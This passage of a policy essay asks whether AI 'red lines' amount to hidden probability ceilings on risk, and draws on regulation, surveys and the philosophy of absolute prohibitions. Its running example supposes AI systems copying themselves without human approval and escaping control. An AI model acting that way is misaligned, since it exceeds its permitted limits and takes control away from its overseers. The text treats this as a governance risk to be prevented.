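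Even over a century, a ceiling of one in 100 million a year adds up to only about one in a million, and Pichai's 10% is 100,000 times that. The quality of the estimates limits this comparison. Russell himself called the 25% a "seat of the pants guess", and a ratio between a proposed limit and a guess is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Russell has also suggested a much stricter ceiling. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero. Nobody can show that a complex system has exactly zero chance of causing extinction, so a ceiling of zero would in practice ban any system that could conceivably cause it. With a ceiling of one in 100 million, developers might one day be able to show that a system meets the limit. On the podcast, Russell preferred to describe the demand as a request for proof that the risk is below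 the limit, and said that this would not ban anything.

Another way to choose p is to weigh the risk against the benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) looks for the highest probability of doom that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar calculation in shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death, measuring benefit by aviation companies' revenue. They doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may miss gains such as basic scientific discoveries. A government that expected those gains at home would probably accept a higher ceiling than one that expected them to go abroad.

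### Laws without a probability

Lawmakers have found it easier to define a catastrophe than to set an acceptable chance of one. California's SB 53 sets the severity threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident but doesn't specify how probable the incident must be for the risk to be "material". One developer could decide that a one in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people is immaterial while another treats a one in a million chance as material, and both could believe they were following the definition.

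The EU AI Act calls for measures that take account of the "severity and probability" of systemic risks, but it sets no maximum probability. Company frameworks can have the same gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a threshold from the AI developer Magic. It concerns a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. A model reaches the threshold if that person would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic did not give a number for that chance.

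In 2024, Koessler and colleagues made an early case for filling this gap. They argue mainly that a risk threshold limits the risk of harm itself, while a capability threshold limits only a proxy for it. A common unit of risk also makes it possible to treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks by looking only at capabilities may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

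They also argue that setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Companies would have to act on their risk estimates as well as produce them. Because the number does not require particular safeguards, developers can replace old safeguards as the technology changes.

Koessler and colleagues' strongest objection to probability ceilings is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on possible attackers. A fixed limit prevents self-serving judgements about how much risk is acceptable, but it also rewards companies for producing low estimates, so it may encourage them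 to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues add that a general-purpose technology has too many effects to foresee, and that people disagree about the value of lives and the right amount of caution. But they point out that companies already make those value judgements whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose an acceptable probability for a harm such as a biological attack. Analysts would then map the steps from a model's knowledge of biology to an attack, and work out how capable the model could be before the risk exceeded the limit. Developers would mostly test for that capability. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want the estimated probability to inform decisions without determining them, which makes their proposal weaker than a binding ceiling.

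Later work has kept the goal and focused on the estimates. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. They propose Bayesian networks, which are models that link uncertain factors and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. In a case study on AI-assisted phishing, they break the danger into measurable parts, such as how convincing the messages are and how many an attacker can send, and combine these into a risk estimate. They do not propose a definitive threshold, and report that no authoritative and universally accepted set exists. Among the company thresholds they reviewed, Meta's start with harmful outcomes, such as widespread fraud, rather than capabilities, but do not set a maximum probability for those outcomes.

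### Best estimate or upper bound

An honest assessor will usually have a range of probabilities in mind, so a ceiling has to specify which part of the range must stay below p. Suppose a laboratory's best estimate of the chance that its model causes extinction is one in 200 million a year, and it is 95% confident that the true chance is below one in two million. The model passes under Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million if the rule applies to the best estimate, but fails by a factor of 50 if it applies to the 95% upper bound.

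"Best estimate" is ambiguous because it could mean the median or the mean of a set of estimates. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so whether the risk exceeds a 10% ceiling depends on which of the two is used.

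This difference matters even more when the ceiling is very low. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a safety argument is sound. If it is sound, the risk is one in a billion a year, and if it is wrong, the risk is one in 1,000. The median and the 95% upper bound are both one in a billion, so the system passes on either measure. But the mean is about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times Russell's ceiling, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. This problem will be common with ceilings as low as one in 100 million, because few people should be anywhere near that confident in an argument about a new technology.

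Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which supports using an upper bound on the probability of extinction. Russell's demand that developers prove they are below the limit also supports an upper bound, since a proof has to rule out higher values. But when there is little evidence, the upper bound will be high for almost any advanced model, including safe ones, and the ceiling will work like a ban until someone gathers better evidence. A best-estimate rule avoids this, but gives a developer whose guess falls below the ceiling little reason to investigate further.

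Governments could therefore agree on a ceiling of one in 100 million and still want different rules. Countries with leading AI companies would tend to prefer a best estimate, which is less likely to stop a safe model, while countries without them would have more reason to insist on an upper bound. In the laboratory example, this choice changes the result by a factor of 100, whereas Russell's proposed range spans only a factor of ten. A treaty would have to specify p, the statistic, the confidence level, and who produces and checks the estimate.

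## Whether red lines are risk tolerances in disguise

A red line contains no number, so its supporters may seem to avoid the hard choices that a probability ceiling requires. The disguise argument says that they make the same choices without stating them. It has three steps:

1. No evidence can show that an advanced AI system has zero chance of crossing a line.
2. A regime that permits any such system therefore permits some chance of a crossing.
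3. That chance is a tolerance, whether or not anyone states it.

If this is right, a red line is a probability ceiling with the number left out. That number is the line's implied tolerance, the probability of harm that a rule allows in practice, whether or not anyone has stated or endorsed it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, make a similar argument about AI companies. In their view, a company that does not state the highest risk it will accept still sets a risk tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders then find that tolerance hard to scrutinise and may not notice if the company later loosens it. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerances.

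Those frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which allow a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. The argument that red lines are risk tolerances in disguise also covers prohibitions that make no exception for safeguards, because someone still has to judge whether a system would cross the line, and that judgement can be wrong.

### What an approval test lets through

Suppose a treaty forbids any system that would copy itself without human approval, and a regulator tests every system before release. One in ten submitted systems would cross this line. The test catches 95% of those and passes 98% of the rest.

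Of 1,000 submitted systems, 100 would cross the line, and five of those pass, along with 882 of the 900 safe systems. About 0.56% of the 887 approved systems would therefore cross. If 40 approved systems are in use, the chance that at least one would cross is 1 − (1 − 0.0056)⁴⁰, or about 20%. The regulator has allowed a one-in-five chance of what the treaty forbids, even though the treaty never mentions a probability.

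The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, 98% of safe systems pass in every row.

| Submitted systems that would cross | Share of those the test catches | Approved systems that would cross | Chance that at least one of 40 would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.56% | 20% |
| 30% | 95% | 2.1% | 58% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.11% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

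The figures in the last column also hold only if the systems are independent. If many of them share a design, they probably share its flaws, so the chance that at least one crosses the line is lower, but several are more likely to cross it together.

A better test reduces the chance but does not eliminate it. To bring the chance for all 40 systems down to one in a million, the test could miss no more than about one in every 4.5 million dangerous systems. Whether any test of an AI system could come near that accuracy is a question about verification, but even a test that accurate could miss one.

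### How advocates describe the standard of proof

Several advocates of red lines accept that some chance of crossing them will remain. IDAIS wrote in its Beijing statement that it is possible to ensure that nobody crosses the lines. But it would accept "quantitative guarantees" from developers as evidence, and any such guarantee short of certainty leaves a chance of failure. IDAIS concluded only that research and good governance "could mitigate most of the risks from AI".

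*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the policy site OECD.AI, links red lines to probability more openly. It defines them as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" and calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross them. Its model is nuclear power, where operators "must prove extraordinarily low failure probabilities before operation". Such a probability is still above zero, and a nuclear regulator has to decide how low it must be.

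The essay uses the nuclear comparison to argue that a regulator can set the required level of safety before anyone knows how to build a plant that meets it, because the level depends on what the public needs, not on what engineers can already do. That is a good reason for a strict standard, but it supports a strict probability ceiling just as much as a red line.

The essay also rejects "statistical error bounds" as sufficient evidence, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards do not behave like random errors. Suppose a safeguard fails on one prompt in 100,000. A test with a few hundred prompts will almost certainly miss the problem, but an attacker who tries a million different prompts is almost certain to succeed. So the error rate per prompt is the wrong measure. A regulator could instead estimate the probability that a determined attacker succeeds within a year, but would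 still have to decide how high a probability to accept.

Stuart Russell supports red lines and also asks for explicit risk limits. The World Economic Forum article he co-wrote asks for "high-confidence guarantees of compliance", like those in nuclear energy and aviation. He told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society and signed the Global Call, also combines the two ideas. In a Chinese-language interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), he says the United States and China should draw shared bottom lines on loss of control and malicious use. He contrasts the 20% risk that some AI pioneers have estimated with the risks that industries such as aviation and nuclear power accept, which he puts far below 1% and sometimes as low as 0.001%. He wants to bring the risk from AI back down to a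 reasonable level, which need not be zero.

The campaign's own language also mixes prohibitions with risk tolerances. The FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines defines the lines as absolute prohibitions, but it also suggests turning companies' voluntary pledges into "shared risk thresholds". The Inter-Parliamentary Union's webinar announcement, *Extreme risks from AI*, says that the Call seeks "categorical prohibitions", then says that the limit of acceptable risk depends on what a society is willing to accept.

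The argument that red lines are risk tolerances in disguise is plainly correct for one use of the term. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic used "red line" for future capabilities that would pose too much risk under its safeguards at the time. Such a line moves whenever the safeguards improve, so it is a judgement about risk.

The other statements show only that many advocates would approve a system on strong but imperfect evidence. The standard of proof for predicting whether someone will obey a rule is different from what the rule permits. A bank may hire a cashier after a background check that is right 99% of the time, but it still forbids all theft.

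### Could a proof bring the chance to zero?

An advocate of red lines could argue that some evidence can show a zero chance. IDAIS would accept mathematical proofs, and the World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues want "deterministic guarantees" for categorically unacceptable events and would use probabilities for other risks.

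This reply is right for simple machines. We can say that a pocket calculator cannot copy itself onto a server without estimating a probability. A proof about a frontier system, however, would apply to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description could be wrong. Someone could also steal the model and alter it until the proof no longer applied. The World Economic Forum article itself recommends extra safeguards for cases where "the safety case breaks down". A proof could reduce the chance of crossing a red line much further than tests could, but not to zero.

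An advocate could instead accept that nobody can prove compliance and refuse to approve any system without a proof. The OECD.AI essay comes close to this position. On whether developers can prove that their systems will not cross a given line, its answer for many systems based on large language models is "probably they cannot". A regulator who followed the essay literally might approve none of the leading models. The disguise argument concerns regimes that permit some systems, so it would not apply to that regime. But such a regime would largely halt frontier AI, whereas the Global Call presents its lines as a way to prevent severe risks while safe innovation continues.

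### The ban on murder

A more common reply is that a ban on murder does not endorse the murders that still happen. Governments know roughly how many to expect, but nobody concludes that the law permits that number. By the same reasoning, some chance that a red line will be crossed can remain without being a risk tolerance.

The comparison with laws against murder works well for red lines that prohibit certain uses of AI. A government that gives an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons breaks the rule deliberately, as a murderer does. The treaty did not approve any step that led to the violation. The remaining risk comes from disobedience, and the parties can condemn every violation while knowing that some may occur.

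It works less well for lines on behaviour, because a regulator approves the systems in advance. The regulator is more like a parole board that releases a prisoner who it thinks has a one in 200 chance of killing someone. The board accepts that chance in return for the benefits of release, though it does not endorse murder and the killing would still be a crime. In the approval example, the regulator accepts a similar chance, 0.56%, for each system.

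Advocates of red lines do not want to rely on the murder model for the worst dangers. A murder law works mostly by punishing people afterwards, but the OECD.AI essay argues that penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A government that relies on approval in advance for this reason has to decide how much doubt to accept.

The murder reply shows that tolerating some chance of an outcome is different from endorsing that outcome, but it does not show that red lines involve no such tolerance. It also shows that crossing a red line is still a violation even if the regulator expected a few crossings, which the disguise argument leaves out.

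### Acts, outcomes and catastrophes

Another reply is that a red line, unlike a ceiling, is a rule about acts rather than outcomes. "Do not torture" forbids an act, but does not require anyone to keep the total amount of torture below some level. On this view, the disguise argument wrongly treats the chance of a bad outcome as part of what the rule permits. Philosophers have developed several accounts of how such rules apply when people do not know what the results of their acts will be.

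The distinction is clear when the party bound by the rule controls the act. A government, for example, knows whether it has given an AI system launch authority. But a developer bound by a ban on self-replication releases a system that may or may not copy itself later, so the forbidden behaviour is an uncertain outcome. The reply therefore fails to show that a behavioural red line allows no risk of being crossed.

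It does show that a crossing and a catastrophe are different events. A system can copy itself without causing any harm, and AI could cause a catastrophe without crossing any agreed line. The chance of a catastrophe under a red line is

P(catastrophe) = P(crossing) × P(catastrophe, given a crossing) + P(no crossing) × P(catastrophe, given no crossing)

In the approval example, the chance of at least one crossing is 20%. If a crossing leads to catastrophe one time in 1,000, the first part of the sum is one in 5,000. The second part covers catastrophes that happen without a crossing, such as one caused by a superintelligence that a developer builds with a person approving every step. If the chance of catastrophe without a crossing is also one in 1,000, the second part is one in 1,250, four times as large as the first.

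How often a treaty implicitly tolerates crossings is therefore a poor guide to how much risk of catastrophe it tolerates. A treaty with a nearly perfect test could still allow a high risk because its lines cover the wrong things, while another might have frequent but harmless crossings and a very low risk. A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe has to count every route to catastrophe in the activity it covers.

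### A number that nobody chose

The treaty does not include the 0.56% in the approval example, and the regulator may not know it. The figure depends on how many dangerous systems developers submit, which the regulator does not control. This suggests another objection to calling it a tolerance, since a tolerance is normally something a person or institution has decided to accept.

The reply is right that the red line does not imply a single number for tolerated risk. If the share of dangerous submissions rises from 10% to 30%, the share of approved systems that are dangerous almost quadruples under the same test. A regulator with a red line can keep that test, but one with a 0.56% limit on that share would have to improve the test until it caught about 98.7% of dangerous systems.

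But someone did choose the test, and could have chosen one that caught 99%. That test might have cost more, delayed releases or rejected more safe systems. Settling for 95% was a decision about risk, even if nobody calculated the resulting risk. Leaving that risk unstated also makes the decision hard for outsiders to scrutinise, as Stelling and colleagues point out. So this reply shows that not every red line is equivalent to a particular ceiling, but the regulator still needs to ask what the test misses.

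### Who is to blame

A red line also makes clear who is at fault. If a system copies itself without approval, its developer has broken the rule. In Fortune (2023), Russell argues that this would give companies a strong reason to design their systems carefully: "If you violate the red lines, your company is at risk."

Blame is harder to assign under a ceiling than under a red line. Suppose a catastrophe happens in a year when the official estimate of its probability was one in 100 million. The estimate was probably wrong, since the alternative is extraordinary bad luck. But a developer that used the approved method could still say it had complied, and if the ceiling covers the combined risk from ten developers, all ten could make the same claim.

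This reply disputes only the conclusion of the disguise argument, that a red line is nothing more than a ceiling, and does not refute any of the three steps leading to it. It partly succeeds. Under a ceiling, lawmakers could also hold developers liable for any harm their systems cause or punish them for dishonest estimates, so red lines are not the only limits that allow blame. The advantage of a red line is that a crossing can occur well before any catastrophe, while courts and governments still exist to respond.

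### A ceiling is also a prohibition

The argument that red lines are disguised risk tolerances also applies in reverse, because a binding probability ceiling is itself a categorical rule with a sharp cut-off. A ceiling of one in 100 million a year forbids a system with an estimated extinction risk of 1.01 in 100 million, however large its benefits, and allows a system at 0.99 in 100 million. With a population of eight billion, these risks amount to 80.8 and 79.2 expected deaths a year. Someone who weighed risks against benefits in each case would be unlikely to ban one system and allow the other because of a difference of 1.6 expected deaths a year.

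Segerie, the Global Call organiser, has described red lines as probability ceilings. In his exchange with habryka, he said that the nuclear industry's red line is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He did not mind if someone added or removed a zero, as long as there was a threshold. One of his examples of a stricter red line for AI would ban the release of any system that a panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. This ban is also a probability ceiling, although it doesn't specify a number.

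Compliance with a ceiling can also be uncertain. Suppose 40 developers each show with exactly 95% confidence that their system's risk is below the limit. If that confidence is well founded, about two of the 40 systems will exceed the limit. Applying the ceiling to the mean estimate of risk would allow for such errors, but the result would then depend even more on the estimator's judgement.

The reverse argument applies only to binding ceilings, and not to the advisory risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend for now.

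### Where the two rules disagree

A red line forbids an event or an ability, while a binding ceiling forbids a level of risk, which people can only estimate. Calling one a disguised form of the other hides this difference, even though both are absolute on paper and allow some risk in practice. The table compares a ban on unapproved self-copying with a ceiling on extinction risk of one in 100 million a year.

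| Case | Ban on unapproved copying | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself once, harmlessly, in a sealed laboratory | Breach | No breach, unless this pushes the estimate above the limit |
| A system never copies itself but has an estimated one in 1,000 chance a year of causing extinction | No breach | Breach |
| A system copies itself without approval, but safeguards keep its estimated risk below the limit | Breach | No breach |
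| Analysts raise their estimate above the limit after finding an error | No change | Breach |

A ceiling also allows trade-offs that a red line rules out. If it covers all dangers together, a developer could offset a higher risk of a biological attack by reducing the risk of a cyberattack. That is efficient if the risk estimates are good, but if they are bad, the developer may give up real protection and get none in return. Under separate red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, staying well within one does not excuse violating the other.

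A red line can also work when nobody trusts the estimates. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, a post on the Alignment Forum by an organiser of the Global Call, argues that AI may pass a point of no return gradually, without obvious warning, and describes red lines as "one of the only ways to prevent us from boiling the frog". A ceiling should also stop this drift, but only if the estimates rise in time. A ban on a specific ability can stop it even if every analyst thinks the risk is low, provided the drafters chose the right ability.

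Experts seem to treat red lines and risk thresholds differently. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), experts' average rating was 1.07 for using red lines to decide when to withdraw or shut down a system, and 0.93 for using them to decide when to pause development. The average was 1.25 for having a threshold for unacceptable risk, but 0.00 for a strict rule based on risk thresholds, such as a ban on deploying any system that exceeds a threshold. The main reason for the lower rating was that current risk estimates are unreliable.

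The comparison is somewhat unfair to ceilings. The survey defined the capabilities behind a red line as unacceptable, so agreeing to stop was the natural answer. Doubts about risk estimates also matter for red lines, because a regulator who cannot estimate how often dangerous systems pass a test does not know how likely an approved system is to be dangerous. Governments could agree to a red line without agreeing on a probability, but whoever later set the pass mark for the approval test would still be deciding how much risk to accept.

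## How absolute prohibitions deal with uncertainty

The dispute over whether red lines contain a hidden tolerance for risk reflects an older problem in moral philosophy, which is how an absolute prohibition applies to an act that only might break it. An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act no matter how much good the act would do. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) gives two examples: Immanuel Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person.

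Huemer considers three rules for applying an absolute prohibition to an act that, on the available evidence, has probability p of being the forbidden kind. The first forbids the act whenever p is above 0. But almost anything a person does has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so someone who accepted Kant's absolute ban on breaking promises could do almost nothing. The second rule forbids the act only when p is 1. People are almost never certain of anything, so the prohibition would almost never apply. The third sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and most of the debate is about whether such a threshold can work.

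An absolute prohibition has to take account of probabilities if it is to guide people who don't know whether an act would break it. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot find out which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would be better. Advice to choose whichever drug is in fact best would be useless to her, and so would a prohibition that depends only on whether an act in fact breaks the rule, whatever anyone believed at the time.

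### Nozick on small chances of harm

In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. One answer he considered was a cut-off for expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The permitted probability would then be lower for a broken neck than for a broken window.

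The difficulty is where to put the cut-off. In the natural-rights tradition that Nozick was discussing, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the cut-off cannot be higher than an expected loss of a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, or a billion pennies, then exposing someone to more than a one in a billion chance of death violates their rights. This is hardly different from forbidding all risk, and Nozick saw no principled way for the tradition to draw the line elsewhere.

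Nozick also explored whether society could allow some risky acts if the people who take the risks compensate anyone they harm. Society could forbid other acts, such as driving by people with epilepsy, if the people made safer compensate those who can no longer drive. Compensation works well enough for a dented car, but nobody can compensate a person who has died.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the problem of uncertainty to argue against absolutism. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and a marksman can save them only by shooting the skier. The marksman believes one ought to kill a murderer to save the victims but must never kill an innocent person, even one who threatens others by accident. Nobody can tell whether this skier knows about the avalanche.

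If the threshold is 5%, the marksman should shoot when the chance that the skier is innocent is 4%, but must let ten people die when it is 6%. Such a sharp line looks arbitrary. Tarsney asks in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* how an act with a 28% chance of breaking a promise could be strictly forbidden when nothing at all is wrong with an act that has a 27% chance.

Jackson and Smith's main objection requires a second skier, who threatens another ten people on a different part of the slope. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. The marksman ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, since 4% is below the threshold in each case. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

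1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 7.84%

This is above 5%, so the marksman must not shoot both. The threshold view apparently requires each shot but forbids taking both. Jackson and Smith then suppose that the marksman can hit both skiers with a single bullet. It would be absurd if killing them were permissible with two bullets but forbidden with one.

Smaller risks only delay the problem. If each act has an independent 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person, the chance that at least one act does so passes 5% at the 52nd act.

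### Juries and moral allowances

The threshold view violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle is that if someone may do A whether or not they do B, and may do B whether or not they do A, they may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. Shooting one skier does not interfere with shooting the other in this way.

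One possible fix is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Shooting the first skier would then use up most of the marksman's 5% and make it wrong to shoot the second. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.005%, a thousandth of the threshold. If every conviction came close to that limit, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,026 convictions, and the courts would have to close.

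If each juror has a separate allowance instead, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence may need to be 99% sure of guilt in the next trial, while a first-time juror hearing the same case would need to be only 95% sure.

Huemer concludes that absolute priority should be rejected. If the certainty that an act would punish an innocent person is a reason of weight W against it, then a probability p that it would do so is a reason of weight p × W. Two equal risks count twice as much as one, and if one benefit outweighs one risk, two such benefits outweigh two such risks. W can be so large that only an extreme emergency would justify knowingly punishing an innocent person, but some emergency would justify it, which an absolutist denies.

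The argument also applies to goods that supposedly outrank others. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who can either relieve poverty or give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, each gift considered separately is a mistake, but giving to both artists is obligatory.

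Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if a rule judges each act only by that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, it cannot do all four of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, absolutely forbid some acts that are not certain to violate the ban, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. The conditions conflict because permitted risks can always be combined to have the same outcomes and probabilities as a forbidden act. Choosing the threshold more carefully does not remove the conflict, whether the threshold limits probability or expected harm.

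Lee-Stronach does not think that the proof refutes absolutism. A rule can escape the proof by comparing an act with its alternatives, for example by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than it needs to be. But Jackson and Smith define an absolute prohibition as one that applies whatever the alternatives are, so such a rule is absolute only in a weaker sense. An absolutist can also escape the proof by denying that a series of acts is ever morally equivalent to a single act with the same total risk, as several replies to Jackson and Smith do in some form.

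### Judging the risk to each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) keep the threshold but apply it to the risk each person faces. Each skier can object to a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, but neither can object to the 7.84% chance that at least one innocent skier is killed, because neither faces that risk. The marksman may therefore shoot both, regardless of the number of bullets. By the same reasoning, courts can be permissible if the risk to each defendant is low enough, even though they will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

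This reply assumes that morality deals with people separately and that no combined person suffers their combined risk. Steuwer writes in a thesis on the separateness of persons that "You and I matter individually, by ourselves."

Huemer objects that the paradox returns if two acts endanger the same person. He also describes a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. A threshold of 10% forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but it permits bombing a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. It even permits letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% chance of death. The missile is certain to kill a million innocent people.

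Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a man who will release a virus if he drives to a shop for running shoes. The virus will spread around the world until it reaches and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each of seven billion people faces a one in seven billion risk, which is far below any threshold. But someone is virtually certain to die for a pair of shoes, so the man is clearly not permitted to go.

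Patrick Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) also replies to Jackson and Smith and, according to Tarsney, defends a version of the threshold view. Barrington (2022) groups such replies with other theories that ignore small enough chances, and warns that their verdicts can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a 6% chance that a skier is innocent exceeds a 5% threshold, but if it is divided into a 3% chance that the skier is lost and a 3% chance that the skier is drunk, each chance falls below the threshold.

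### Counting choices

Tarsney defends thresholds differently, starting with the charge that they are arbitrary. Suppose a man has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If the chance that he promised is 50% or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he has no reason to prefer the game.

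At 49% this argument fails, because the game now has a 51% chance of giving him an enjoyable and innocent afternoon, while painting has only a 49% chance of being that good or better. So the 50% threshold is not arbitrary, since it follows from the absolutist's own ranking. But it is far too lenient for serious wrongs. A judge should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and Tarsney accepts that absolutists may need stricter principles for such cases. His argument shows only that the threshold cannot be higher than 50% in simple cases.

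In the case of the two skiers, Tarsney suggests that absolutists should judge one choice at a time. They already forbid telling a lie now to avoid telling five later, so they do not add up wrongs over a lifetime. The marksman faces two choices, one for each skier, and may shoot both. This holds even if one bullet is used for both, since the marksman could have spared either one.

But suppose the marksman can only shoot both skiers with one bullet or shoot neither. Shooting is then a single choice with a 7.84% risk, so it is forbidden and 20 people die. Tarsney admits that it is extremely counterintuitive for the permission to kill both to depend on whether the marksman could have killed just one.

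### Lesser goods with a limited value

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend the view that one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. They argue that orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, can accommodate this view when outcomes are uncertain.

One way to do this within the theory is to cap the total value of lesser goods. Suppose saving a life is worth 1, while preventing headaches is worth less than 0.05 in total, however many there are. Saving a life for certain then always comes first. A 6% chance of saving a life is worth 0.06 and also comes first, but a 4% chance is worth only 0.04 and loses if there are enough headaches. The 5% threshold now follows from the values of the goods.

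The paradox disappears too. Suppose two acts would each prevent headaches worth 0.045, and each has a 4% chance of killing someone. Either act alone is justified. Together they prevent headaches worth less than 0.05 but have an expected harm of 0.08, so doing the first makes the second wrong. This does not violate Huemer's principle, because each act is permissible only if the agent does not do the other.

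The drawback is that preventing headaches here becomes less valuable if someone has already prevented many elsewhere, though the people in pain here would not notice the difference. If we count only the headaches that one agent prevents on one occasion, we again have to decide which acts belong together. According to *Duty and Doubt*, deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, usually hold that it is wrong to kill one person for organs that would save five. This theory does not explain why, because it is about the value of outcomes.

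### Endangering as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply wrongness by probability. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to maximize some value, as an investor tries to maximize returns. But if lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it is unclear why a small chance of saying something false should express a small amount of disrespect.

Tenenbaum treats killing, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk as different acts governed by different rules. A high-speed car chase endangers people and may be justified to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a rude driver. A parent may take a child with a severe nut allergy to a public place, since small risks need only modest reasons. Whether an act counts as endangering depends on more than the probability of harm. Tenenbaum imagines being such a bad shot that a passenger in his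 car would be in more danger than someone he fired at from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting would count as endangering.

Absolute rules apply to what people do intentionally, and what people do intentionally depends on what they know. A host with a duty to serve vegetarian food to vegetarian guests has to find out whether a guest is vegetarian, and a good guess based on where the guest grew up is not enough. If the host cannot find out, the duty no longer applies in its original form, though other duties may replace it.

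One objection is that stakes matter even when the evidence stays the same. Tenenbaum imagines a man who charges children $20 to pet his llama and knows that it does not spit. The man then hears that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that being spat on would leave her in agony for life. He should turn her away, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. Tenenbaum replies that, with so much at stake, the man may no longer count as knowing that the llama will not spit. Many people would find it simpler to say that he was never quite certain, and that the small chance of it spitting now matters more.

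Tenenbaum accepts a version of the conclusion that Jackson and Smith regard as absurd. In Tenenbaum's view, an office worker may occasionally bring a dog to work even though one colleague in a large company has an allergy that would cause a serious reaction, but only if the colleague and the dog got stuck in a lift together. If the worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, an accident is likely sooner or later. Each trip is as safe as before, but the series of trips is a different act, and Tenenbaum considers it wrong. Similarly, a careful cyclist might sensibly ride to one concert but refuse to cycle to work every day for ten years.

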